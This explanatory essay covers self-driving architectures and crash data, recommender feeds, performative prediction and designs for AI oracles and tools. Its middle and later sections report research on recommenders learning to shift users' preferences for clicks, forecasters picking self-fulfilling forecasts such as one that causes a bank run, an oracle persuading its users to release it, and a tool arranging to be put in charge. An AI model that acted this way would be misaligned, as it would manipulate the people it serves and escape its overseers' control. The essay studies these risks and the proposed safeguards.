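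The argument is persuasive against pure imitation, but planning ahead is only as good as the predictions it uses. In chess, a program can compute from the rules exactly what position each move will produce. The Uber car also planned ahead, but for several seconds its plan would have been sound only if the woman had been standing still or moving along the next lane. An end-to-end car also doesn't have to imitate human drivers. McKinsey notes that some newer designs use reinforcement learning, which can expose a network to situations that no human driver in the data faced. The network is then trained to maximise a reward, which someone has to write.

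### Has the field returned to modules?

In 2022, Russell predicted that designers would return to separate modules within about a decade, and he gave Waymo as an example of the modular approach. He expected deep learning's weaknesses to become apparent, perhaps by contributing to the failure of flagship projects such as self-driving cars. He also thought engineers would value being able to inspect what a system knows and to improve it by supplying knowledge instead of more data.

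Tesla and Wayve have moved away from separating perception and decision, and Waymo has done so to some extent. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is partly modular and partly end-to-end. Its components exchange *learned embeddings*, lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training rather than from an engineer's definition, and training can adjust all the components together. The model also produces explicit objects, their attributes and a map of the road. Waymo's researchers have also explored a more purely end-to-end design. Vanhoucke's 2025 talk *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* includes the example of EMMA, a model based on Google's Gemini that takes in camera images and text and outputs the points the car should drive through.

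Waymo still rejects a single black-box system. Waymo (2026) says that it has reduced the number of models in the car but added a separate AI-based safety system that monitors every path the main system proposes. It calls this layer "non-negotiable". Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that rivals' reliance on single end-to-end systems brings risks. He was talking about competitors, as Elluswamy was when he criticised modular cars, so neither statement is independent evidence.

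So far the prediction looks wrong about the trend, since the best-known companies now train more of the car's software as one system than they did in 2022. However, Russell said that modular representations can be learned from data, and the objects and road maps inside Waymo's model fit that description. The decade he named also has about six years left.

Waymo's extra layer is more like the Volvo braking system that Uber switched off than a separation between perception and decision. A second system can catch a bad plan whether the first is modular or end-to-end, as long as the two do not make the same mistakes. The NTSB mainly criticised Uber's safety culture, but it also accepted that a system still in development would sometimes misidentify objects, and concluded that testing on public roads therefore needs several layers of redundancy.

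### What do the crash figures show?

The largest set of figures for driverless cars comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
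| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

On these figures, Waymo's cars had about 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 82 percent fewer with any injury, regardless of who was at fault. They also had 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The comparison is with everyone driving a passenger vehicle on the same kinds of road in the same areas. It excludes motorways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most.

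Waymo produced the comparison, but it used crash reports that federal rules require and published the data so that others can repeat the analysis. Its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed papers. One adjustment favours Waymo by raising the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, which is a more serious limitation. Waymo says that nobody has the mileage data to calculate a local rate for sober drivers. Its advantage over them would presumably be smaller.

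The figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars drive more safely than humans do on average in these cities. But they don't support the modular design, because Waymo's current car is a hybrid and its cars drove those miles on many versions of the software.

Comparing Waymo with Tesla would not isolate the effect of keeping perception and decision apart either. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes Waymo's cars as building a detailed three-dimensional model of their surroundings, and Tesla's planned Cybercab as having eight cameras and no radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Tesla began its robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025 with human safety monitors in the cars. A monitor can prevent a crash that the software would have caused, so a low crash rate under supervision is weaker evidence that the software is safe.

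The reduction in crashes also depends on location. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.56, so its reduction compared with human drivers is 90 percent in San Francisco and 71 percent in Phoenix. Two companies with equally safe cars could therefore report quite different reductions just because they operate in different places.

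To isolate the effect of the design, a company would have to run both versions for a very long time on the same streets, with the same sensors and safety checks. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a fleet with none would have to drive about 14 million miles before its record was unlikely to be luck. If one design had one serious crash per 100 million miles and the other had two, each would have to drive roughly a billion miles before the difference was unlikely to be chance.

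## What do recommender systems show about a predictor that makes decisions?

When a social media feed makes a bad decision, the only effect may be a change in someone's tastes or opinions, which is much harder to measure than a crash caused by a self-driving car.

Most large feeds work in three steps. The software gathers hundreds of posts that a user might see. A learned predictor estimates how likely the user is to click on each one, reply to it, share it or watch it to the end. A ranking rule then turns these reports into a decision about the order of the posts, by combining each post's estimates into a score and putting the highest-scoring posts at the top.

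The ranking rule can be very simple. When Twitter (now X) published much of its ranking code in 2023, the main score was a weighted sum of predicted probabilities, including those of a like (weight 0.5), a repost (1) and a reply (13.5). Suppose the predictor gives one post a 10 percent chance of a like and a 0.1 percent chance of a reply, and another a 2 percent chance of each. On likes and replies alone, the first scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 13.5 = 0.06 and the second scores 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 13.5 = 0.28. The second post ranks higher, although the user is five times as likely to like the first. The score also gives an angry reply the same weight as a grateful one. As with the news company's headlines, the order depends on values that people chose.

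### The predictable clicker

Russell's main complaint is that a recommender system can get more clicks by changing its users, which is a worse problem than badly chosen weights. In the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?*, a 2022 interview, he says that the way to get the most clicks is to send people a chain of content that makes them click more readily in future, rather than to send them what interests them. On Practical AI, he said that the algorithms mould each user into "a predictable clicker". *Human Compatible* adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, so a system could gain by making its users more extreme.

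Predictability alone doesn't help the company, since a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), including Russell, give two more direct reasons why changing users might benefit the company. Some tastes have more content to satisfy them than others, and a strong taste can produce more engagement than a mild one.

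Russell's confidence in the claim has varied. On Practical AI in 2020, he described it as something the algorithms had already done. On 80,000 Hours that year, he called his account "totally hypothetical" because he had not seen the code that Facebook or Google runs. In the 2022 interview, he said that the claim rests on mathematical models and that nobody outside the companies knows the real answer, because the companies do not share their records of trillions of interactions a week.

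The claim therefore holds only if the company rewards its system for engagement over a long period and the system's choices can change what users click on. The first condition is plausible for at least some products. Carroll and colleagues report growing interest in reinforcement learning for recommendation, with significant performance gains from work led by YouTube and Meta, among others. This does not establish how much any particular feed depends on reinforcement learning.

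### Ten rounds with two items

Suppose a feed shows a user either item A or item B in each of ten rounds. The user clicks on A 50 percent of the time. They click on B 40 percent of the time when they first see it and 80 percent of the time after that.

| Item shown | Clicks in round 1 | Clicks in rounds 2 to 10 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.5 | 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Always B | 0.4 | 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 | 7.6 |

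A one-step rule picks the item more likely to get a click now, so it shows A in every round. A long-run rule picks B, which loses 0.1 clicks in the first round compared with A and gains 0.3 in each later round. B is ahead after only two rounds, by 1.2 clicks to 1.0. If the feed runs indefinitely with a discount factor γ, always showing B is worth 0.4 + 0.8γ/(1 − γ) and always showing A is worth 0.5/(1 − γ). B is better whenever γ is above 0.25, and reinforcement learning usually uses values close to 1.

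The calculation is the same whether or not the change is good for the user. B could be a jazz programme that takes some getting used to, or a series of videos about a conspiracy theory. Ordinary life also changes people's tastes. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain.

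Russell accepts that a rule against ever changing a user's preferences would be unreasonable. He told the World Economic Forum that reading the *Financial Times* changes a person's preferences too, and that nobody wants people to remain newborn babies. Complaints are a poor guide to which changes are acceptable, because people who have adopted a new view usually think that it is correct and that they were wrong before. Russell thinks moral philosophy has no good answer yet to whether a system should serve the user as they were when they opened the account or as they are now.

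### Supervised learning only?

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Russell suggested a much simpler practical measure, a rule against using reinforcement learning to recommend content. An agency could enforce it roughly as the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, perhaps by first trying a recommender on test groups to see whether their views became more extreme or their tolerance of violence rose. Supervised learning would remain legal. Russell conceded that it could narrow a user's interests, but he did not think it would deliberately shift them in one direction.

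The example with two items supports the distinction up to a point. The one-step rule never shows B for the sake of later clicks, but it can still end up showing B by accident. Suppose the engineers occasionally insert a random item to collect data, and the user happens to see B. The user now clicks on B 80 percent of the time, the retrained predictor estimates this correctly, and the one-step rule shows B from then on. The user has changed just as much as under the long-run rule. Carroll and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which one-step systems influenced users in systematically undesirable ways.

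Supervised learning can also predict effects beyond the next click. Engineers could train a model on old records to predict how many items a user will click on in the month after seeing a given post, then rank posts by that number. If the records include people who acquired a taste for B, this feed will favour B without reinforcement learning. Conversely, a reinforcement learner with γ = 0 counts only the next click, so it picks A.

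A regulator who wanted the effect Russell describes would do better to limit how far into the future the objective counts engagement. The limit would also have to cover the company's choice between versions of its software, because that choice can select for long-run effects, as the news company's choice among its ten click predictors did.

### Simulated users

Two groups of researchers have checked whether standard methods find such strategies. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated five users and a feed that recommends 30 articles to each of them, from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing articles from the opposing side made the simulated users more likely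 to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75 percent. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on field research which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

Under this rule, a recommender can get more clicks by changing the user. Thirty left-wing articles would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks from the strong left user if the user didn't change. If ten right-wing articles were enough to push the user to the limit, those ten would get only one click between them, but the next twenty left-wing articles would get 15, for a total of 16.

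The program used Q-learning and found a strategy of this kind. It tested left-wing users' reactions for roughly the first quarter of the session. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles until the halfway point, and mostly left-wing articles after that. It did the reverse for right-wing users. The centrist's preferences did not respond to the recommendations in this way, and the program showed the centrist what they already liked. Kasirzadeh and Evans define *user tampering* with a test that amounts to the rewiring experiment applied to a feed. A system exploits user tampering if it would have learned different recommendations in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences.

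The result shows that a standard algorithm can learn to manipulate users when this increases its reward, even if nobody describes manipulation to it. It doesn't show how often manipulation would be rewarded in reality, because the researchers built the opportunity into the environment, and they call their model of polarisation greatly simplified. More surprisingly, a crude alternative earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first ten rounds and then sticking to whichever source had done best. In that environment, at least, a company could therefore have given up manipulation with little loss of reward. Yet the learning program adopted the polarising strategy each time the researchers retrained it.

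Carroll and colleagues asked whether a company could predict such changes before releasing a new recommender. They represented a user's preferences as a list of numbers that change in response to what the user sees, following rules taken from earlier work in economics. They then trained a network on records of past choices to infer how preferences would change under a recommender that had not yet run. This worked almost as well as knowing the true rules. The method requires an assumption about how people choose between items given their preferences, and the users were again simulated.

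In Carroll and colleagues' main example, the long-run recommender drove the whole group's preferences towards one spot. The one-step recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly. With random recommendations, which they use to approximate having no recommender, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

To decide which shifts to flag, they compare how much users value the items they choose with how much they would have valued the same items if their preferences had developed "naturally". In symbols, the distance is

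D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜ(safe)],

where xₜ is the item the user picks at time t, uₜ is the user's preferences under the recommender, and uₜ(safe) is what those preferences would have been under random recommendations. If an item is worth 0.9 to the user as he is and would have been worth 0.3 to him otherwise, it adds 0.6 to the total. A person who came to love jazz through the feed would also raise the total, so the measure flags harmless changes along with harmful ones. Carroll and colleagues intend this, as they want a cautious measure.

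By their evaluation, the long-run recommender did 35 percent worse than the one-step recommender, which did 40 percent worse than a recommender that they penalised for shifting preferences. They trained the penalised recommender to do well by the same standard, so the 40 percent figure is not independent evidence that the penalty makes people better off. They also say that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind happens in practice.

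### What ranking changes on the screen

The field evidence is clearest about what people see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking in February 2023 with 806 users. They compared the posts the algorithm put at the top of each person's feed with the most recent posts from the accounts the person followed. Among political posts, 62 percent of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of the recent ones, and 46 percent expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38 percent. The users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked, and said those posts made them feel worse about the other side.

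This is good evidence that engagement is a poor proxy for what people want to read. It doesn't show that the algorithm made anybody permanently angrier, because each user rated a small set of posts on the spot.

Studies of YouTube have mostly not found that its recommendations lead ordinary viewers towards extremism. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020 for *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. Most views of extremist channels came from a small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. They generally subscribed to such channels or followed links from other sites, and YouTube rarely recommended the videos to people who did not subscribe. For *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian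 and colleagues (2024) had automated accounts copy real people's viewing histories and then follow only the recommendations. For heavy viewers of partisan videos, the recommendations led to less partisan viewing than the people's own choices did. YouTube had announced in 2019 that it would recommend less borderline content, so neither result rules out a stronger effect before then.

### What ranking changes in people

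The largest experiments on beliefs took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, in a collaboration between Meta and outside academics. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues studied 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users. For three months, some kept the normal feed and others got the newest posts first. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil language, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge and polarisation did not change detectably.

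In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) kept the algorithm but cut the share of posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some of their 23,377 participants. They found no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes, and could rule out effects larger than about 0.12 standard deviations. An effect of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

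These results are evidence against a large, quick effect on political attitudes. They are weaker evidence about slow effects, because three months is short compared with the years participants had already spent on the platforms. Critics also pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the "normal" feed differed somewhat from the usual one.

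Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result for YouTube in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a video site, filled it with real YouTube videos about policy questions, and varied how one-sided the recommendations were. Across nearly 9,000 participants, the recommendations affected what people watched but had only limited effects on their opinions. The main caveat is that each session was brief.

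Two experiments on X did change attitudes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. The extension moved posts up or down the feed if they expressed hostility to political opponents or contempt for democratic norms. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder. The researchers chose the posts for their hostility, so the experiment shows that ranking can affect feelings but is weaker evidence of how much X's own ranking does.

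For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithm used X more and became more conservative on several current issues. For example, they were about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise. Their party loyalty and hostility to the other party did not change. People who moved from the algorithm to the chronological feed showed no comparable change.

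The two groups probably differed because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following those activists after the algorithm was switched off. The 2020 experiments mostly took an algorithm away from people who were used to it, so they could have missed a lasting effect that happened earlier.

That is the best field evidence so far that a ranking system can change its users in a lasting way, but it doesn't confirm Russell's explanation. A feed that favoured conservative accounts for any reason, including a one-step prediction of clicks, could have had the same effect. If the system had increased clicks by making people on both sides more extreme, we would also expect users to have become more hostile, and they did not. To test his explanation, a company would have to give one group a feed optimised for the next click and a similar group a feed optimised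 for clicks over the long run, then check whether the second group's tastes moved towards those that are easiest to satisfy. None of these experiments did that. They also changed the feeds of only scattered individuals, so they could not detect how politicians and publishers change what they produce when everybody's feed rewards engagement.

### LeCun and the click-through objective

Russell often uses recommendation feeds to argue that people do give powerful machines the wrong objective. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he recounted an online exchange with LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. By Russell's account, LeCun first said that nobody would be so "extremely stupid" as to give a powerful machine the wrong objective. Russell asked about Facebook's click-through objective, and LeCun replied that the company no longer used it and, when asked why, said it had been the wrong objective.

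In a 2019 Facebook discussion of an article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, LeCun wrote that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Later in the discussion he offered Facebook as an example of successful correction. He said the company had "stopped maximizing clickthroughs several years ago", had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before, and had begun to favour posts shared by friends over posts from publishers. Russell then gave the reason, which was that clicks had been the wrong objective.

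Both have a point. Facebook did put a poor objective into a system that reached billions of people, which refutes the claim that companies never would. But LeCun's claim was about superintelligent machines without safeguards, and he regarded the Facebook case as unremarkable. He argued that nobody can foresee every effect of an objective, so people must be able to update it when bad effects emerge, as they do with laws.

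In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, from leaked documents, that Facebook's researchers had warned that the replacement ranking of 2018, which gave great weight to comments and shares between friends, was rewarding outrage. Facebook changed the objective again, but somebody first had to notice its effects on people. Russell pointed out in the same discussion that these effects are much harder to measure than pollution, which governments can at least tax.

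## Can a system that only predicts still steer the world?

A feed affects people by choosing what they see. A system that only publishes forecasts can affect them too, because people act on forecasts, and what they do can change the outcome. A bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts lead drivers to take other roads, and share price forecasts lead people to buy or sell. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions *performative* in *Performative Prediction* (2020).

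A performative forecast can affect its own score by changing people's behaviour, which changes the outcome the forecast is scored against. When engineers train a forecaster on old records, its forecasts can't affect the recorded outcomes. Whether a forecaster steers the world therefore depends on whether anything in its training or selection favours forecasts that score well by changing the outcome.

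### Accurate forecasts and low-loss forecasts

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. If forecasts are performative, the distribution depends on the model in use, so Perdomo and colleagues write it as D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters. They define the *performative risk* of a model as its average loss on the data that it helps to produce:

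PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ).

Here Z is an example and ℓ is the loss. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk among the available models. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this model produces. Retraining a stable model on new data gives the same model.

The two can differ even in a simple case, which Perdomo and colleagues illustrate with a biased coin. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening if nobody publishes a forecast. Once somebody publishes one, the chance becomes 70 percent plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 percent.

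| Forecast | Resulting chance | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72% | 0.2020 |
| 72.2% (stable) | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| 75% (optimal) | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

Only the stable forecast is accurate. The optimal forecast exaggerates, which adds a small error but makes the event slightly more certain, and the gain in certainty outweighs the error.

Retraining leads to the stable forecast. If a model fitted to the old data forecasts 70 percent, the event then happens 72 percent of the time. The retrained model forecasts 72 percent, and the event happens 72.2 percent of the time. The gap between the forecast and the actual rate shrinks tenfold each round.

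Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere at a rate of at least γ. Its slope must not change faster than some rate β as the parameters or the data change. Finally, the data must not be too sensitive to the model. If changing the parameters by a distance d moves the distribution by at most εd, then ε must be less than γ/β.

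If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the event never happens when the forecast is 50 percent or more and always happens when it is lower. A road might behave roughly like this if drivers avoided it whenever an app predicted a jam. Retraining in the example makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 100 percent forever, and no stable forecast exists.

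They also prove that if the loss is strongly convex and does not change too quickly with the data, every stable model lies within a distance proportional to ε of every optimal one. Whether engineers end up with a stable model or an optimal one therefore matters little when forecasts have little influence, but it can matter a great deal when a small change in the forecast sets off a panic.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

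Suppose a newspaper's program publishes the chance of a run on a bank, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. If the forecast is below 50 percent, most people leave their money in the bank, and the chance of a run is 10 percent. If the forecast is 50 percent or more, enough people withdraw to raise the chance to 95 percent. Forecasts of 10 percent and 95 percent would therefore both be accurate once published.

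The *log score* of a forecast is its log loss with the sign changed, so higher is better. The expected scores of the two accurate forecasts are

10 percent: 0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.9 × ln 0.9 ≈ −0.33

95 percent: 0.95 × ln 0.95 + 0.05 × ln 0.05 ≈ −0.20.

A program that knows how depositors respond, and picks its forecast to maximise its score, publishes 95 percent and causes the run, because the score rewards certainty. Auditors would find nothing wrong with its record, since runs would follow about 95 percent of such forecasts. If the risk in the calm case were 1 percent instead of 10, the calm forecast would have the higher score, about −0.06, and the same program would keep the bank open.

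A program trained only to fit past data need not behave this way. Suppose the records come from years when the newspaper published no forecasts, and 10 percent of banks in a similar position had a run. The program forecasts 10 percent, 10 percent of banks have a run, and retraining leaves the forecast unchanged. Training never compares this outcome with what would happen if the program forecast 95 percent, so the higher score it would get by doing so has no effect on its forecasts.

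But fitting past data does not guarantee the better outcome. If a bug had made the first version forecast 60 percent, depositors would have withdrawn their money, runs would have occurred in 95 percent of the new records, and retraining would have fixed the forecast at 95 percent. The program would have caused runs by accident, without searching for a higher score. Unlike a score-maximiser, a program of this kind would not get better at causing runs as it became more capable.

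### Can a different scoring rule help?

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast cannot affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956 and that most later work has left it implicit. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) asked whether any scoring rule could reward honesty without this assumption. They count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is public.

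When a forecast can affect the outcome it predicts, every strictly proper scoring rule fails in some situations: exactly one forecast is honest, but another scores higher. If the way the outcome depends on the forecast is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth relationships, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

Oesterheld and colleagues have a bank-run example too, in which the chance of a run varies smoothly with the forecast p:

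p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The honest forecasts are 10, 60 and 90 percent, because those values make the second term zero. Under the squared loss, an honest forecast of 90 percent has an expected loss of 0.09. A forecast of 100 percent raises the chance of a run to 94.6 percent, so it is both inaccurate and harmful, but its expected loss is only 0.054, the lowest possible in this example.

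Events with two outcomes allow a partial remedy. If the designers know a limit on how strongly the forecast can affect the outcome, they can build a scoring rule whose best-scoring forecast is as close to honest as they like. But the reward for accuracy then varies enormously with the probability. The designers might have to pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and only a few cents for accuracy near one half. A model trained with such a rule might therefore be poor at predicting events with a probability near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with the desired property has this drawback.

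Where several honest forecasts exist, the rule also favours either the highest or the lowest. Designers who know that a bank run is bad could make the rule favour the lowest, but that would give the forecaster an objective about the world, which they were trying to avoid.

Even the partial remedy fails when there are three or more outcomes. Some error remains under any proper scoring rule, and it grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. The simulations used random linear relationships, so this figure is only a rough guide to the size of errors in practice. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but its model includes audits and has only two outcomes.

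Oesterheld and colleagues think it is more promising to change how the program arrives at its forecast than to change how the forecast is scored. The program would treat the outcome's probability as fixed while it improves its forecast, then update the probability and repeat. Under suitable conditions this leads to an honest forecast, as retraining does. A prediction market in which each trader has little influence has nearly the same effect. The procedure does not favour one honest forecast over another, so it removes the motive to cause a bank run. But the forecast it reaches depends on where it starts, so it could still reach one that causes a run.

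### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Another way to remove the motive is to score a forecast only when nobody reads it. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call such a system a *counterfactual oracle*. An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. As a worst case, they assume that it is arbitrarily intelligent and that some possible answer would persuade its users to release it.

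After the oracle has written its answer, a random device decides what happens. Usually it shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally there is an *erasure*, in which nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system then waits for the event, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is the quantity in question, S is a proper scoring rule and I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. A manipulative answer gains nothing, because the oracle gets no reward in any case where somebody reads it. Its best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

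In the bank example, the oracle would forecast 10 percent, and publishing that forecast would leave it accurate. The oracle's forecasts are less accurate when publishing them changes the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rorke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the prediction. A company that would otherwise have made 6 made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones. For that company, an accurate published forecast would have been 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

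This gap can be useful when someone asks about future dangers, because they want to know what would happen without a warning so that they can prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point by contrasting self-fulfilling prophecies with the self-negating ones that a good warning should produce.

The design works only for questions that an automatic system can check. Checking an answer about whether a medical treatment works, for example, would require people to test the treatment during an erasure, without having seen the oracle's answer. During an erasure, people must also go without an answer, however urgently they need one, and must not put the same question to a second oracle. If they did, the first oracle's best answer would allow for how they might react to the second oracle's answer. Only erasures provide training data, so if one answer in a hundred is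 erased, collecting 10,000 scored answers takes about a million questions.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures occur only in an imagined world the system uses for planning. People would then never lose an answer, but the oracle's accuracy would depend on how well the imagined world matched the real one.

Armstrong and O'Rorke also suggest a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can choose only from a short list of answers that people have judged safe. It suits questions whose best answer doesn't change when people hear it. Splitting a long answer between several such oracles can remove the protection, because people may have checked only that each part is harmless by itself. For example, two five-bit oracles can together send any of 1,024 messages.

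### Incentives that training can reveal

The case for fitting past data assumes that training ignores the effects of forecasts. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how easily this assumption can fail. An incentive exists if some behaviour would improve the score. It stays *hidden* if the learning algorithm behaves as though it did not exist. Changing the algorithm can reveal the incentive even if the scoring rule stays the same.

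In the simplest test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both are zero on average, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first stops varying in the next round and becomes trivial to predict. Exaggerating therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but avoids a larger error later.

Ordinary training, which adjusts the program to reduce its current loss, almost never led to exaggeration. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a common technique that trains many programs in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A program that exaggerates makes its own future easier to predict, so it is more likely to be copied. With large populations, the programs often learned to exaggerate. The same selection effect arises when a news company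 tries ten click predictors and keeps the most successful.

A second test used a game in which cooperating loses 0.5 points now and gains 1 point in the next round. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the program should never cooperate, but population-based training often led to cooperation. Plain Q-learning also led to cooperation in three of five runs, without any selection between programs. The Q-learning program usually repeated its previous action, so when it cooperated, it was usually also receiving the gain from cooperating in the round before. Its estimates wrongly credited that gain to the current action. Limiting the time horizon of a recommender's objective might therefore fail to limit what the recommender learns.

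Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, moves each program between copies of the environment, so that any later benefit from its actions goes to another program. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to ordinary levels in both tests, although programs still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time when there were ten of them and selection happened after every step.

Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news feed, where articles could change both readers' interests and which readers came back. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but also changed the readers more. The researchers had built these effects into the simulation, so the results show what training can exploit but don't measure how much real feeds change people. At accuracies below 60 percent, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, so engineers who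 tested only weak recommenders could have concluded that it was safer.

### Tool AI and AI services

So far the forecasters have answered narrow questions. Some researchers think that even very powerful AI could work similarly, giving people information and leaving the decisions to them.

In a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the institute had neglected the difference between a *tool* and an *agent*. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* recounts the argument. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

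*Tools versus agents* quotes Karnofsky's definitions of the two kinds of system. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely effects and some alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate these steps in nearly all modern software. Since a tool isn't instructed to get its recommendation adopted, he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone.

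A user who reviews a tool's plans would reject a crude mistake, such as a plan to prevent human suffering by killing everybody. But the tool still searches for actions that score well on an objective, so it can find the same loopholes as an agent with that objective. Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that the tool's summary might leave out a plan's most important drawback, even though nobody designed it to mislead. The user also has to understand the plan well enough to catch what the objective leaves out, which becomes harder as the tool becomes more capable.

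*Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan may be to let the AI act. Suppose a company asks an AI tool for the cheapest way to run its warehouses. The tool itself is one of the company's most valuable resources, so the best plan may well include putting it in charge. The tool can recommend this honestly, and the company may agree.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, criticises the habit of treating superhuman AI as a single rational agent, a concept that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He proposes a set of limited AI services instead. Some of these services can act, unlike Karnofsky's tools, so his proposal does not rely on confining AI to prediction.

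### The Scientist AI

The most developed recent proposal comes from the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a *Scientist AI* with two main parts: a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is developing the idea.

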